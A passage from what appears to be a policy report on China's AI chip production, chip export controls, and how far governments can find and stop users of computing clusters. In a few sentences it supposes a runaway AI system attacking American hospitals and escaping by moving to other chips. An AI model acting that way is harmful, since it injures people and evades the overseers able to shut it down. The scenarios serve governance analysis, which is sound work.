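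The 950's advertised speed can easily mislead because it is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the H100's is for 8-bit. The two speeds are similar, at 2,000 trillion operations a second for the 950 and 1,979 trillion for the H100, but the 950 has a TPP of 2,000 × 4, or 8,000, about half the H100's 15,800. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* nonetheless places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200. Counting each 950 as a full H100 would raise Huawei's 2026 output from 880,000 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents.

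### Fabrication and memory

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is expected to make most of the processors for the 950. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. That limits the speed of each chip, but probably not how many Huawei can make in 2026.

A rough calculation shows why. Each 950 contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 400 square millimetres each. A standard wafer has room for about 143 of them. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of SMIC's small phone processors work, and the same density of defects would leave about 35% of the larger Ascend dies usable, or 50 per wafer. The 1.07 million chips in the 950 series would then need

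1,070,000 × 2 ÷ 50 ≈ 43,000 wafers,

or about 3,600 a month. In SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a semiconductor research firm conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Even if the true yield were a third of the assumed one, the 950 would use less than a fifth of that capacity.

Analysts at JP Morgan are more cautious about SMIC's output. They also estimate that it takes six months to get from starting a wafer to completing a chip, and two more for packaging and assembly, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. At that pace, a wafer started in June 2026 would not become a finished product until 2027, and new factory capacity would take about eight months to increase the supply of chips.

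Memory is the tighter limit. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips, and Huawei and other designers have already used much of it. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that SemiAnalysis expects this to reach 30,000 a month in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

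### Why forecasts for 2026 differ fivefold

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 805,000 chips that year to about 300,000 in 2026, unless smuggling or CXMT's growth made up for the shortage of HBM. Around the same time, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all models, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

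| Estimate for 2026 | Amount | Method | Rough H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 300,000 chips | Expected HBM supply | 150,000 to 240,000 |
| Bloomberg, relayed by RCR Wireless | Up to 1.6 million dies | Huawei's reported plan | Up to 630,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Each source of memory added up | 880,000 |

The highest estimate, from Epoch AI, exceeds the lowest, from SemiAnalysis, almost entirely because it includes 430,000 chips that use older HBM and 750,000 that use none. Epoch AI also expects 320,000 chips to use newly made or newly smuggled HBM, which is almost exactly the SemiAnalysis figure. SemiAnalysis expected older HBM to run short by the end of 2025. It was probably right about the shortage but did not anticipate how far Huawei would design around it.

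Bloomberg's figure counts dies, and a 910C contains two. The 600,000 planned 910Cs would use 1.2 million of the 1.6 million dies. The two sources therefore do not agree, although Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies is numerically close to Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips.

Huawei's expected revenue is a partial check on the shipment figure. If it earns $12 billion from 1.5 million chips, the average price is $8,000. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT, so either the 950PR sells for much less or Huawei will ship fewer than 1.5 million chips. The first explanation is plausible because the 950PR uses cheap memory and makes up half of the total.

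### Other designers and the total

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power that Chinese designers produce. On that assumption, the industry will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (Huawei's 880,000 ÷ 0.8), including 220,000 from other companies such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu. Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but low yields and scarce HBM could keep it from reaching that target. JP Morgan expects 300,000 to 350,000. If Cambricon's chips average a third of an H100, which is only an assumption, JP Morgan's range equals 100,000 to 117,000 H100-equivalents, which is consistent with the estimate of 220,000 for all companies other than Huawei.

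These figures can be combined with the estimates of China's foreign chips. Chinese companies officially held 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 463,000 that were foreign and lawfully bought leaves about 700,000, which is Huawei's earlier output.

| Part of China's stock, end of 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully and still working | 350,000 |
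| Huawei chips made before 2026 | 700,000 |
| Huawei chips made in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese designers' chips made in 2026 | 220,000 |
| Chips smuggled in by the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million |

The total is probably too low. It leaves out the earlier output of smaller Chinese designers and chips smuggled in 2026, which could add as many as a million H100-equivalents. China's share of about 10% in the customs data would imply a total of roughly 5 million. The total also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

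The US government now allows H200 sales to China under licence, but few of these chips seem to have entered use. According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), the licensed chips were still not moving in September 2026. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described "a paucity of orders" from China (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, they would add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year.

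### How the Chinese state governs computing power

China's AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public, buildings and network operators. China has no single law on computing clusters, so an assessor has to check whether each set of rules lets officials learn who uses a cluster and stop that use.

The best-known rules cover AI services. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials can demand information about training data and suspend a service. But registration identifies who offers a model but not which chips trained it. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so a company could train a large model for its own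 use without registering.

China's rules on data-centre and cloud providers and their customers come closer to meeting both conditions. Providers need a telecoms licence and must collect customers' real names. Officials can order a provider to close an account and threaten the provider's licence if it refuses. As in India, customers can still use nominees to hide their identity. The rules also add little where a company uses its own chips, though in that case the owner is usually the user.

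Chinese officials have a good idea of where the clusters are from the planning process. Under the "East Data, West Computing" programme, which began in 2022, the government directs new data centres towards eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap power. A project that will use more than about 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year also needs an energy review. That is a constant load of about 570 kilowatts, enough for only about 285 modern AI chips at two kilowatts each. Officials should therefore learn of almost any site big enough to train a large model before construction begins. The review covers the owner and the expected power use, but not future tenants.

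A national computing network would add information about how chips are used. Reuters reported in 2025 that officials wanted to connect public data centres by 2028 and sell their spare capacity through a shared platform. The platform would record who booked which chips, and its managers could refuse a job, but it would not record work that a company ran privately on its own machines.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese regulators had told state-funded data-centre projects to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. These limits affect which chips a data centre runs but give officials no information about who uses them.

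| Chinese measure | Do officials learn who uses a cluster? | Can they stop that use? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services | No, only who offers the service | They can suspend the service |
| Licences and real-name rules for cloud providers | Yes, for rented chips | Yes, through the provider |
| Data-centre planning and energy reviews | Owner and site only | Mainly before construction |
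| National computing network | Yes, for work booked through it | Yes, for the same work |
| Limits on foreign chips | No | They can block purchases |
| Police and security powers | Yes, case by case | Yes |

Police and security powers fill many of the gaps. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to assist police and state security agencies, so officials who already suspect a cluster can demand its records and have it disconnected. Finding a suspicious cluster is harder, because developers have no known general duty to report large training runs.

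New legislation might change that. In November 2026 China announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This normally includes training, so the standards could cover models that developers never release. But the announcement is only a plan, and many Chinese technical standards are voluntary unless a law or regulator makes them binding. An assessor should not count the planned standards towards coverage until a text specifies who must report what.

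On paper, the Chinese government meets both conditions of coverage for most rented chips, which the US government does not do at home. How well this works in practice is largely unknown, because the Chinese authorities publish little about inspections of AI clusters. The stepwise discount for missing records and false names should therefore be at least as large for China as for other countries.

### Do US controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

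Analysts disagree about how US controls are affecting China's chip industry. Some think the controls speed the growth of a stock of computing power that no outside authority can inspect. Others think the controls will keep that stock small for years.

Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in 2025, after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. Huawei executive Eric Xu says that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due three quarters earlier than first planned.

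Losing access to Nvidia also gives Chinese developers a reason to improve Huawei's software, which lags years behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which developers find faults, Huawei fixes them, and better software attracts more developers. There are also signs that China is investing in equipment. Besi, a Dutch company whose machines bond chips on top of one another, made 45% of its sales in China in late 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argue that more curbs will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency. However, many of these commentators write for state media and have an interest in discouraging the curbs.

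Domestic market share can overstate the growth of China's chipmakers because it also rises when foreign sales fall. If Chinese companies bought 1 million foreign chips and 500,000 domestic ones in one year, then 200,000 foreign and 600,000 domestic ones in the next, the domestic share would rise from 33% to 75% while total purchases fell by almost half. Huawei's success in China could likewise be partly due to Nvidia's absence. China was also subsidising its chip industry long before the October 2022 controls, so they cannot explain all of the industry's growth.

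Those who think controls keep the industry small point to how little computing power it produces. In Epoch AI's median forecast, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese-made HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from China, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would still make only 11% as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

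The gap may be wider in practice. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with 79% on paper. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

The forecasts behind this second view also have weaknesses. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 300,000 chips for 2026 now looks five times too low, because Huawei found a substitute for scarce memory. Epoch AI bases its figures for smuggled HBM on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative. Comparisons with Nvidia can also hide a large absolute increase. On optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would be a small share of world output but four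 to six times China's entire current stock.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the controls are separated by what they restrict. Limits on selling finished chips to China increase demand for Huawei's, while limits on memory and chipmaking machines reduce how many Huawei can make. Peddie notes that Huawei admits it can't meet existing demand. Extra demand therefore can't raise its output much in 2026 or 2027, though it can encourage investment that raises output later. For the next two or three years, the evidence favours those who expect China's output to stay small relative to Nvidia's. After 2030 either side could be right, depending on whether China's memory makers expand as planned and whether Huawei can stack processors in large numbers.

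The controls matter less for outside inspection than the first argument implies, because American officials cannot readily inspect Nvidia chips in China either. When a Chinese company replaces an H20 with an Ascend, the US government mainly loses its influence over future deliveries and any information a licence application would have contained.

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The current Trump administration held its first in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

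Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Afterwards both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by the end of November. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for replying. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

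The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

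Either government could use the incident channel to ask the other to shut down a cluster. Nothing published requires the other to agree, investigate or even reply, and neither government has a right to check what happened.

Suppose an AI system running on 2,000 chips in China's Guizhou province is attacking American hospitals. American officials could send Beijing the network addresses used in the attacks. Chinese officials could find the data centre, make the operator name its customer, and close the account or cut the power. If the attacks stopped, the Americans would not know whether Chinese officials had shut the system down or it had moved to other chips. The Americans might also hesitate to share their evidence, since it could reveal how they monitor Chinese networks.

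If the attacking system ran in Virginia and the targets were in China, China would make the request to the United States. American officials would need the provider's cooperation or a court order, and the provider might never have verified who its customer was. China's government, if it wanted to, could probably act faster against a system running in China than the US government could against one in Virginia.

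### Counting chips under Chinese authority

Chips outside US control may still be subject to another government's rules. Whether China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents count as covered depends on whom the rules are meant to stop, as it does for Alibaba's data centres in Malaysia.

If the aim is to slow China, none of China's chips count as covered. If the aim is to stop a fraud ring that steals from Chinese citizens, and officials could identify and cut off the users of 70% of the chips in time, about 2 million H100-equivalents would be covered. The 70% figure is only illustrative. Officials would not cut off a hacking group that Beijing employs. Groups that attack only foreigners fall in between, because officials could stop them but might have little reason to.

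A runaway AI system is harder to classify. Xi's statements about human control suggest that the Chinese government would want to stop one. But officials would first have to learn about it, and a developer might delay telling them because it feared punishment or hoped to regain control alone. If the system belonged to the Chinese military, outsiders might never hear about it. An assessor could count rented commercial chips as covered against runaway systems, but give them much less weight because detection could be slow, and exclude military clusters.

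China's authority over its chips also weakens when they leave the country. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If an Egyptian company bought 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and ran them itself, China could withhold spare parts and future chips, but only Egypt could readily send inspectors or cut the power. Those chips should therefore be assessed mainly under Egyptian law, just as Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre are assessed mainly under Malaysian law.

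## Control at the chip factory and control at the data centre

Egyptian inspectors could examine Huawei chips in an Egyptian data centre, but they could not influence how many chips Huawei makes. A government with authority over chip factories can limit how many chips reach the market and who gets them first, but it may never learn who uses them. Factories are attractive places to regulate because only a few companies can make AI chips, while thousands of buildings can house them. How much factory regulation adds to coverage depends on what happens to the chips after they leave.

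### The supply chain

An AI chip starts at a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints dozens of layers this way and cuts the wafer into dies. A packaging plant joins one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Server makers then install the finished chips, usually eight or more to a machine, and distributors sell the machines to data centres.

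| Stage | Main suppliers | Home countries | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | One for the most advanced (ASML); three for older types (ASML, Nikon, Canon) | Netherlands, Japan | Dutch and Japanese licences; US tool rules |
| Fabrication | Three at the leading edge (TSMC, Samsung, Intel); SMIC some years behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States; China | US foundry rule |
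| High-bandwidth memory | Three (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron); CXMT on a small scale | South Korea, United States; China | US memory controls |
| Advanced packaging | A few large firms, including TSMC, ASE and Amkor | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | US foundry rule |
| Server assembly | About a dozen large firms, including Foxconn, Quanta, Super Micro and Dell | Taiwan, United States, China | US licences for servers with covered chips |
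| Sale | Probably hundreds of distributors and dealers | Most trading countries | US licences; Malaysian permits |
| Data centre | Thousands of sites, many without AI chips | Cloud regions with AI chips in about 33 countries | US remote-access rule; identity duties in India and China |

On the projection used earlier, the world will add about 33 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power in 2026. Chinese designers will account for about 1.1 million of them, and companies outside China will supply the remaining 97%, roughly. TSMC makes nearly all of those companies' AI chips.

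The United States can't run these controls alone, because most of the factories are in other countries. In *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, Chuang (2026) reports that Taiwan's economics ministry plans to align its export rules with the US foreign direct product rule, as part of a trade agreement with Washington. Taiwanese officials could then stop a shipment under their own law. TSMC already has a strong reason to follow the American rules, because its factories depend on American equipment.

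### Controls on tools and memory

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) tightened its controls on chipmaking tools and placed new ones on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the rules added controls on 24 types of equipment, including machines for lithography and for etching, cleaning and inspecting wafers. A machine made in Europe or Asia can fall under US law if it contains a chip made with equipment based on American technology and the seller knows that the machine is going to China.

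The Bureau left some export controls to allies. US law covers foreign lithography machines for making advanced chips, however little American content they have, unless the exporting country controls such machines itself, as the Netherlands and Japan do. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

Governments have more influence after a sale over chipmaking tools than over chips, because a lithography machine needs regular servicing and spare parts. But officials still have to know what a factory makes and judge how it will use the equipment, much as they judge how a buyer will use chips. One exception lets certain blacklisted factories buy equipment for older chips if they are not making advanced ones. The Bureau's warning signs include a physical connection between a customer's factory and another that makes advanced chips.

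The memory control applies to HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A memory stack on an H100 delivers about 670 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 6 for each square millimetre, well over the limit. Sellers from the United States and close allies can ship HBM below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre to China without a licence if the chip's designer buys it directly and it goes straight to the packaging site. These conditions should make it harder for dealers to pass the memory on to Huawei.

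Controls on tools and memory will become less effective as Chinese companies learn to make their own.

### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025, the Bureau put Sophgo on the Entity List with 15 other companies from China and Singapore.

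Lennart Heim, the analyst who commented on the Texas smuggling case, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies of this design, which had probably gone to Huawei. Huawei's 910C contains two dies and has 0.79 times the speed of an H100, so the dies could provide at most

3,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.79 ≈ 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The real figure is lower, because some dies will have been faulty and Huawei needs scarce HBM to use the rest. Huawei's output already includes these dies, so adding them to China's total would count them twice. Even so, the upper limit is more than 60 times the 18,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors in New York say smugglers sent to China in a few weeks of 2025.

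A foundry can easily miss such an order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file. Even with the file, it is hard to work out how fast the chip will be. Foundries had been told to look out for products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip), but the Bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits on speed.

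A customer could also order dies that look harmless and have another company combine them. Suppose a designer orders dies with 28 billion transistors each and tells the foundry they are for video processing. A packaging company then joins two dies to HBM, making a product with 56 billion transistors. The foundry never sees the finished product, and a single die would not have triggered the warning.

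### The foundry rule of January 2025

The Bureau responded with the foundry due diligence rule, which reverses the burden of proof. Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or newer process falls into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a. ("16-nanometre" refers to a manufacturing generation. Lower numbers are newer, and most leading AI chips use 7 nanometres or below.) Morrison Foerster add that the chip is presumed to be designed or marketed for data centres, which rules out some licence exceptions. Unless the company can rebut the presumption, it needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world.

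The Bureau chose the manufacturing process as the trigger because a foundry always knows which one it is using. It accepted three kinds of evidence that a chip was not a controlled one:

- An approved or authorised designer could attest, for instance with a datasheet, that the chip fell below the performance limits, as ArentFox Schiff explain.
- A foundry that packaged the chip itself, outside China and Macau, could attest that the finished product had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.
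- An approved packaging company could make the same count, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*.

The Bureau named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Boeing, and 24 approved packaging companies. A designer outside the list could be "authorised" if it was headquartered in Taiwan or an allied country, had no Chinese parent and let the foundry report on it to the Bureau every quarter. Since April 2026, such a designer has also had to apply for approval, and its authorisation lapses 180 days after it applies. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot join either list.

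Counting transistors in the finished package prevents companies from avoiding the limit by combining dies. In the example above, the packaging company would have to report 56 billion transistors, so the presumption would stand and the chip would need a licence. Many consumer products still fall below the 30-billion limit. Apple's A17 Pro phone chip has 19 billion transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion.

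The rule's effect also depends on enforcement. In August 2026, a member of the House of Representatives was still asking the government to enforce it, according to *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* (Tom's Hardware).

### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the exits

Under the original rule, a Chinese designer could still use TSMC if TSMC or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had few enough transistors. The November 2026 rule ended this. According to ETNews, a Korean trade newspaper, a transistor count from either company no longer rebuts the presumption that the chip needs a licence if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Only approved or authorised designers can still avoid the licence requirement, and Chinese companies cannot obtain either status.

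ETNews says the aim is to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia from splitting their designs into chips below the limit. It also reports that smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor counts. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners therefore also needs approval or a licence.

TSMC acted within a day or so of the rule taking effect. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), the company ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence. It will generally limit these customers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. It will also look more closely at customers' shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders through intermediaries in Europe or the United States.

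One of Reuters' sources said some Chinese AI chip designers could use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If the source is right, some Chinese designers kept access for almost 22 months under a rule that followed the discovery of TSMC dies in Huawei processors.

The stricter rule affects many chips unrelated to AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, reports that it threatens supplies for smartphones, televisions and cars. A Chinese phone chip with 15 billion transistors could pass TSMC's transistor count on 18 November but needed a licence the next day. The Bureau has made evasion harder by dropping a test that separated phone chips from AI chips reasonably well, and Chinese designers of ordinary products bear much of the burden.

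### Halving supply for two years

Suppose a region starts with 1 million H100-equivalents. Without any limit on supply, it would receive another 1 million in the first year and 2 million in the second. Each year, 10% of the chips that were there at the start fail or go out of use. After two years the region would have

(1.0 × 0.9 + 1.0) × 0.9 + 2.0 = 3.71 million.

If controls at the factory halve deliveries in both years, it would have

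(1.0 × 0.9 + 0.5) × 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.26 million.

Halving supply therefore reduces the region's computing power by 39% compared with no controls, but the region still has more than twice as much as it started with. Even cutting off all supply would leave it with 810,000 H100-equivalents.

The result depends heavily on how fast deliveries are growing. If the region normally received a constant 300,000 chips a year, halving deliveries for two years would reduce its final stock by only 21%. Factory controls work best when demand is growing quickly and old chips soon make up a small part of the total, as has been true of AI chips since 2022.

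A rival supplier would weaken the controls. If local chipmakers replaced 30% of the missing deliveries each year, the region would end up with about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, 27% fewer than without controls.

Now suppose data-centre rules let an authority identify and cut off the users of 60% of the region's chips. The table shows the computing power outside that authority's control after two years.

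| | Normal supply | Supply halved |
|---|---|---|
| No data-centre control | 3.71 million | 2.26 million |
| Authority over users of 60% of chips | 1.48 million | 0.90 million |

In this example, the data-centre rules achieve more than the supply cut, and the two together leave less than a quarter of the original amount. But the 60% is an assumption, and would be hard to maintain while the region's stock more than doubled. If the authority could reach only 20% of the chips, data-centre control alone would leave almost 3 million uncontrolled, and halving supply would be the better choice.

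Data-centre control can also work sooner. An authority that had these powers from the first day could immediately act on users of 600,000 of the region's original chips, while a factory order issued that day would affect none of those chips.

### Where to concentrate effort

The main argument for controlling chips at the factory is that there are few companies to supervise. The Bureau's 2025 rule put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make advanced AI chips, and each can check the many designers and packaging companies it works with. One compliance department at TSMC can affect more chips than officials in dozens of countries could find by visiting data centres.

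Concentration also makes each mistake more serious. The Sophgo orders may have given Huawei up to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Speedmatrix's largest known orders, though very large for a company renting out chips, came to about 97,000. Supervising one foundry takes fewer resources than supervising 12 operators the size of Speedmatrix, but a customer who deceives the foundry can gain far more than one who deceives a single operator.

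Upstream control may also weaken. Ansari warns that the dominance of a few manufacturers is ending, which limits the time for building controls into the chips themselves. Such controls, for example a meter that counts a chip's operations, would allow rules applied at the factory to affect how chips are used later. Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An assessor should therefore leave them out of an estimate for 2026.

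The argument for controls at data centres is that a chip's use can change long after it leaves the factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted part of this argument in November 2026, when it presented its new rule as bringing remote access into line with its controls on physical shipments. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, which is close to the 1.1 million that Chinese designers will produce in 2026. Ending those rentals could therefore matter as much to China's computing power as stopping a year of domestic production. But many more companies rent out chips than manufacture them, and a customer using a front company may escape the rental companies' checks.

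If the aim is to slow China, the strongest case is for controls on chipmaking tools and on memory, since scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already limits Huawei's output. Controls on large rentals of computing power come next. Further limits on ordinary Chinese phone chips seem harder to justify, unless the Bureau has evidence that designers were using them as cover.

If the aim is to stop a criminal group or a runaway AI system, most additional effort should go to data centres. These actors would rent, steal or buy chips that someone else had already obtained lawfully, rather than order wafers from TSMC. Halving the world's chip supply would raise chip prices but wouldn't identify who was using the chips.

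### Mistaking control of production for control of use

A large share of chip production gives a government influence only over future deliveries. TSMC's dominance therefore doesn't show that the United States and its allies control nearly all AI computing power, although people often infer this.

ByteDance, a Chinese company, could for example have rented the chips for its planned cluster in Malaysia even if every company upstream in the supply chain had followed the rules. The cluster's 36,000 B200s depend on ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and memory from one or more of the three main suppliers. Nvidia, an approved designer, sells the chips openly for data centres. The foundry rule is meant to catch designers who misrepresent what they are making, so it would not have stopped the plan.

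An assessor can avoid this error by checking both conditions of coverage for each cluster. For most chips that have left TSMC, the company cannot identify the user or stop the use.

In the first worked example, a country with 100,000 H100s, coverage was 55%. TSMC made the processors in all of them, so an assessor who measured coverage by share of production would have put it at 100%.

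## Whether the uncovered remainder is enough for an unauthorised actor

In the example of a country with 55% coverage, the 45,000 uncovered H100s would be far too few for a state trying to match the leading American developers, but many more than a criminal group needs to run a finished model. Whether rules deny computing power to an unauthorised actor therefore depends on how much the actor needs and how much it could get from the uncovered chips.

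### The denial test

Let N be the world's stock of AI computing power, s the share of it that is uncovered, and u the part of that share the actor can actually obtain. If the actor needs an amount R, denial succeeds only if

s × u × N < R.

For example, take the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, and suppose that 5% were uncovered and the actor could obtain 1% of those:

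0.05 × 0.01 × 20,000,000 = 10,000.

That is ten times too much if the regime is meant to stop an actor who needs 1,000, but still too little for an actor who needs 100,000. With the working figure of 50 million for December 2026, the same percentages leave 25,000.

Rearranging the test gives the coverage that a regime must exceed:

1 − R ÷ (u × N).

| Actor's need in H100-equivalents | Coverage needed, world stock of 20 million | Coverage needed, world stock of 50 million |
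|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | None | None |

In the table, u is always 1%. An actor that needs 1 million H100-equivalents would therefore fail even without any rules, because 1% of 50 million is only 500,000. Its own lack of money or suppliers would be stopping it, so an assessor shouldn't credit the rules with its failure.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also argues that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only from their proportion. Its draft agreement would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept together outside monitored sites.

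### Choosing values for the test

Some of the chips sold are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. In the first example, an actor that wanted computing power immediately could therefore have used only 8,000 or 6,000 of the 10,000.

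The 5% for s is roughly the share of chips that nobody can trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a facility can be before an international AI agreement becomes unenforceable. It starts from Epoch AI's data, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) have a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for.

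But 5% is a minimum, because knowing who owns a chip does not show who is using it. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power and no general law that makes companies renting it out identify their customers. For a regime aimed at a criminal group, the uncovered share, s, could easily be more than half. If half of 50 million H100-equivalents were uncovered, an actor who needed 1,000 would have to obtain only one in every 25,000 of the uncovered ones.

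The hardest value to estimate is u, which depends on the actor's money, contacts and ability to pass for an ordinary customer. According to The Wire China, the Texas smuggling ring agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s. That would be about 0.7% of a million uncovered H100-equivalents, so a u of 1% describes a well-funded operation rather than a small group with little money.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300 in November. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so one H100-equivalent costs about $2.90 an hour. Renting 16 H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost around $110,000, while 1,000 would cost $6.9 million and 100,000 would cost $690 million. Money therefore limits u for an actor with large needs but hardly at all for one with small needs.

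The price had fallen by 7% since the end of October, and The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The fall may have had other causes. Still, when a rule removes Chinese tenants, the chips they rented go back on the market, which could make it easier for an unauthorised actor without a Chinese connection to rent them.

Published values of R differ a thousandfold because people disagree about which models are dangerous. Four of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Reaching those limits in 100 days at 40% of peak speed would take between 290 and 290,000 H100s. With 50 million H100-equivalents in the world and u at 1%, the lowest limit requires 99.94% coverage and the highest requires 42%, so two assessors who agree on every fact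 about chips can still disagree about whether coverage is sufficient.

### How the test changes over time

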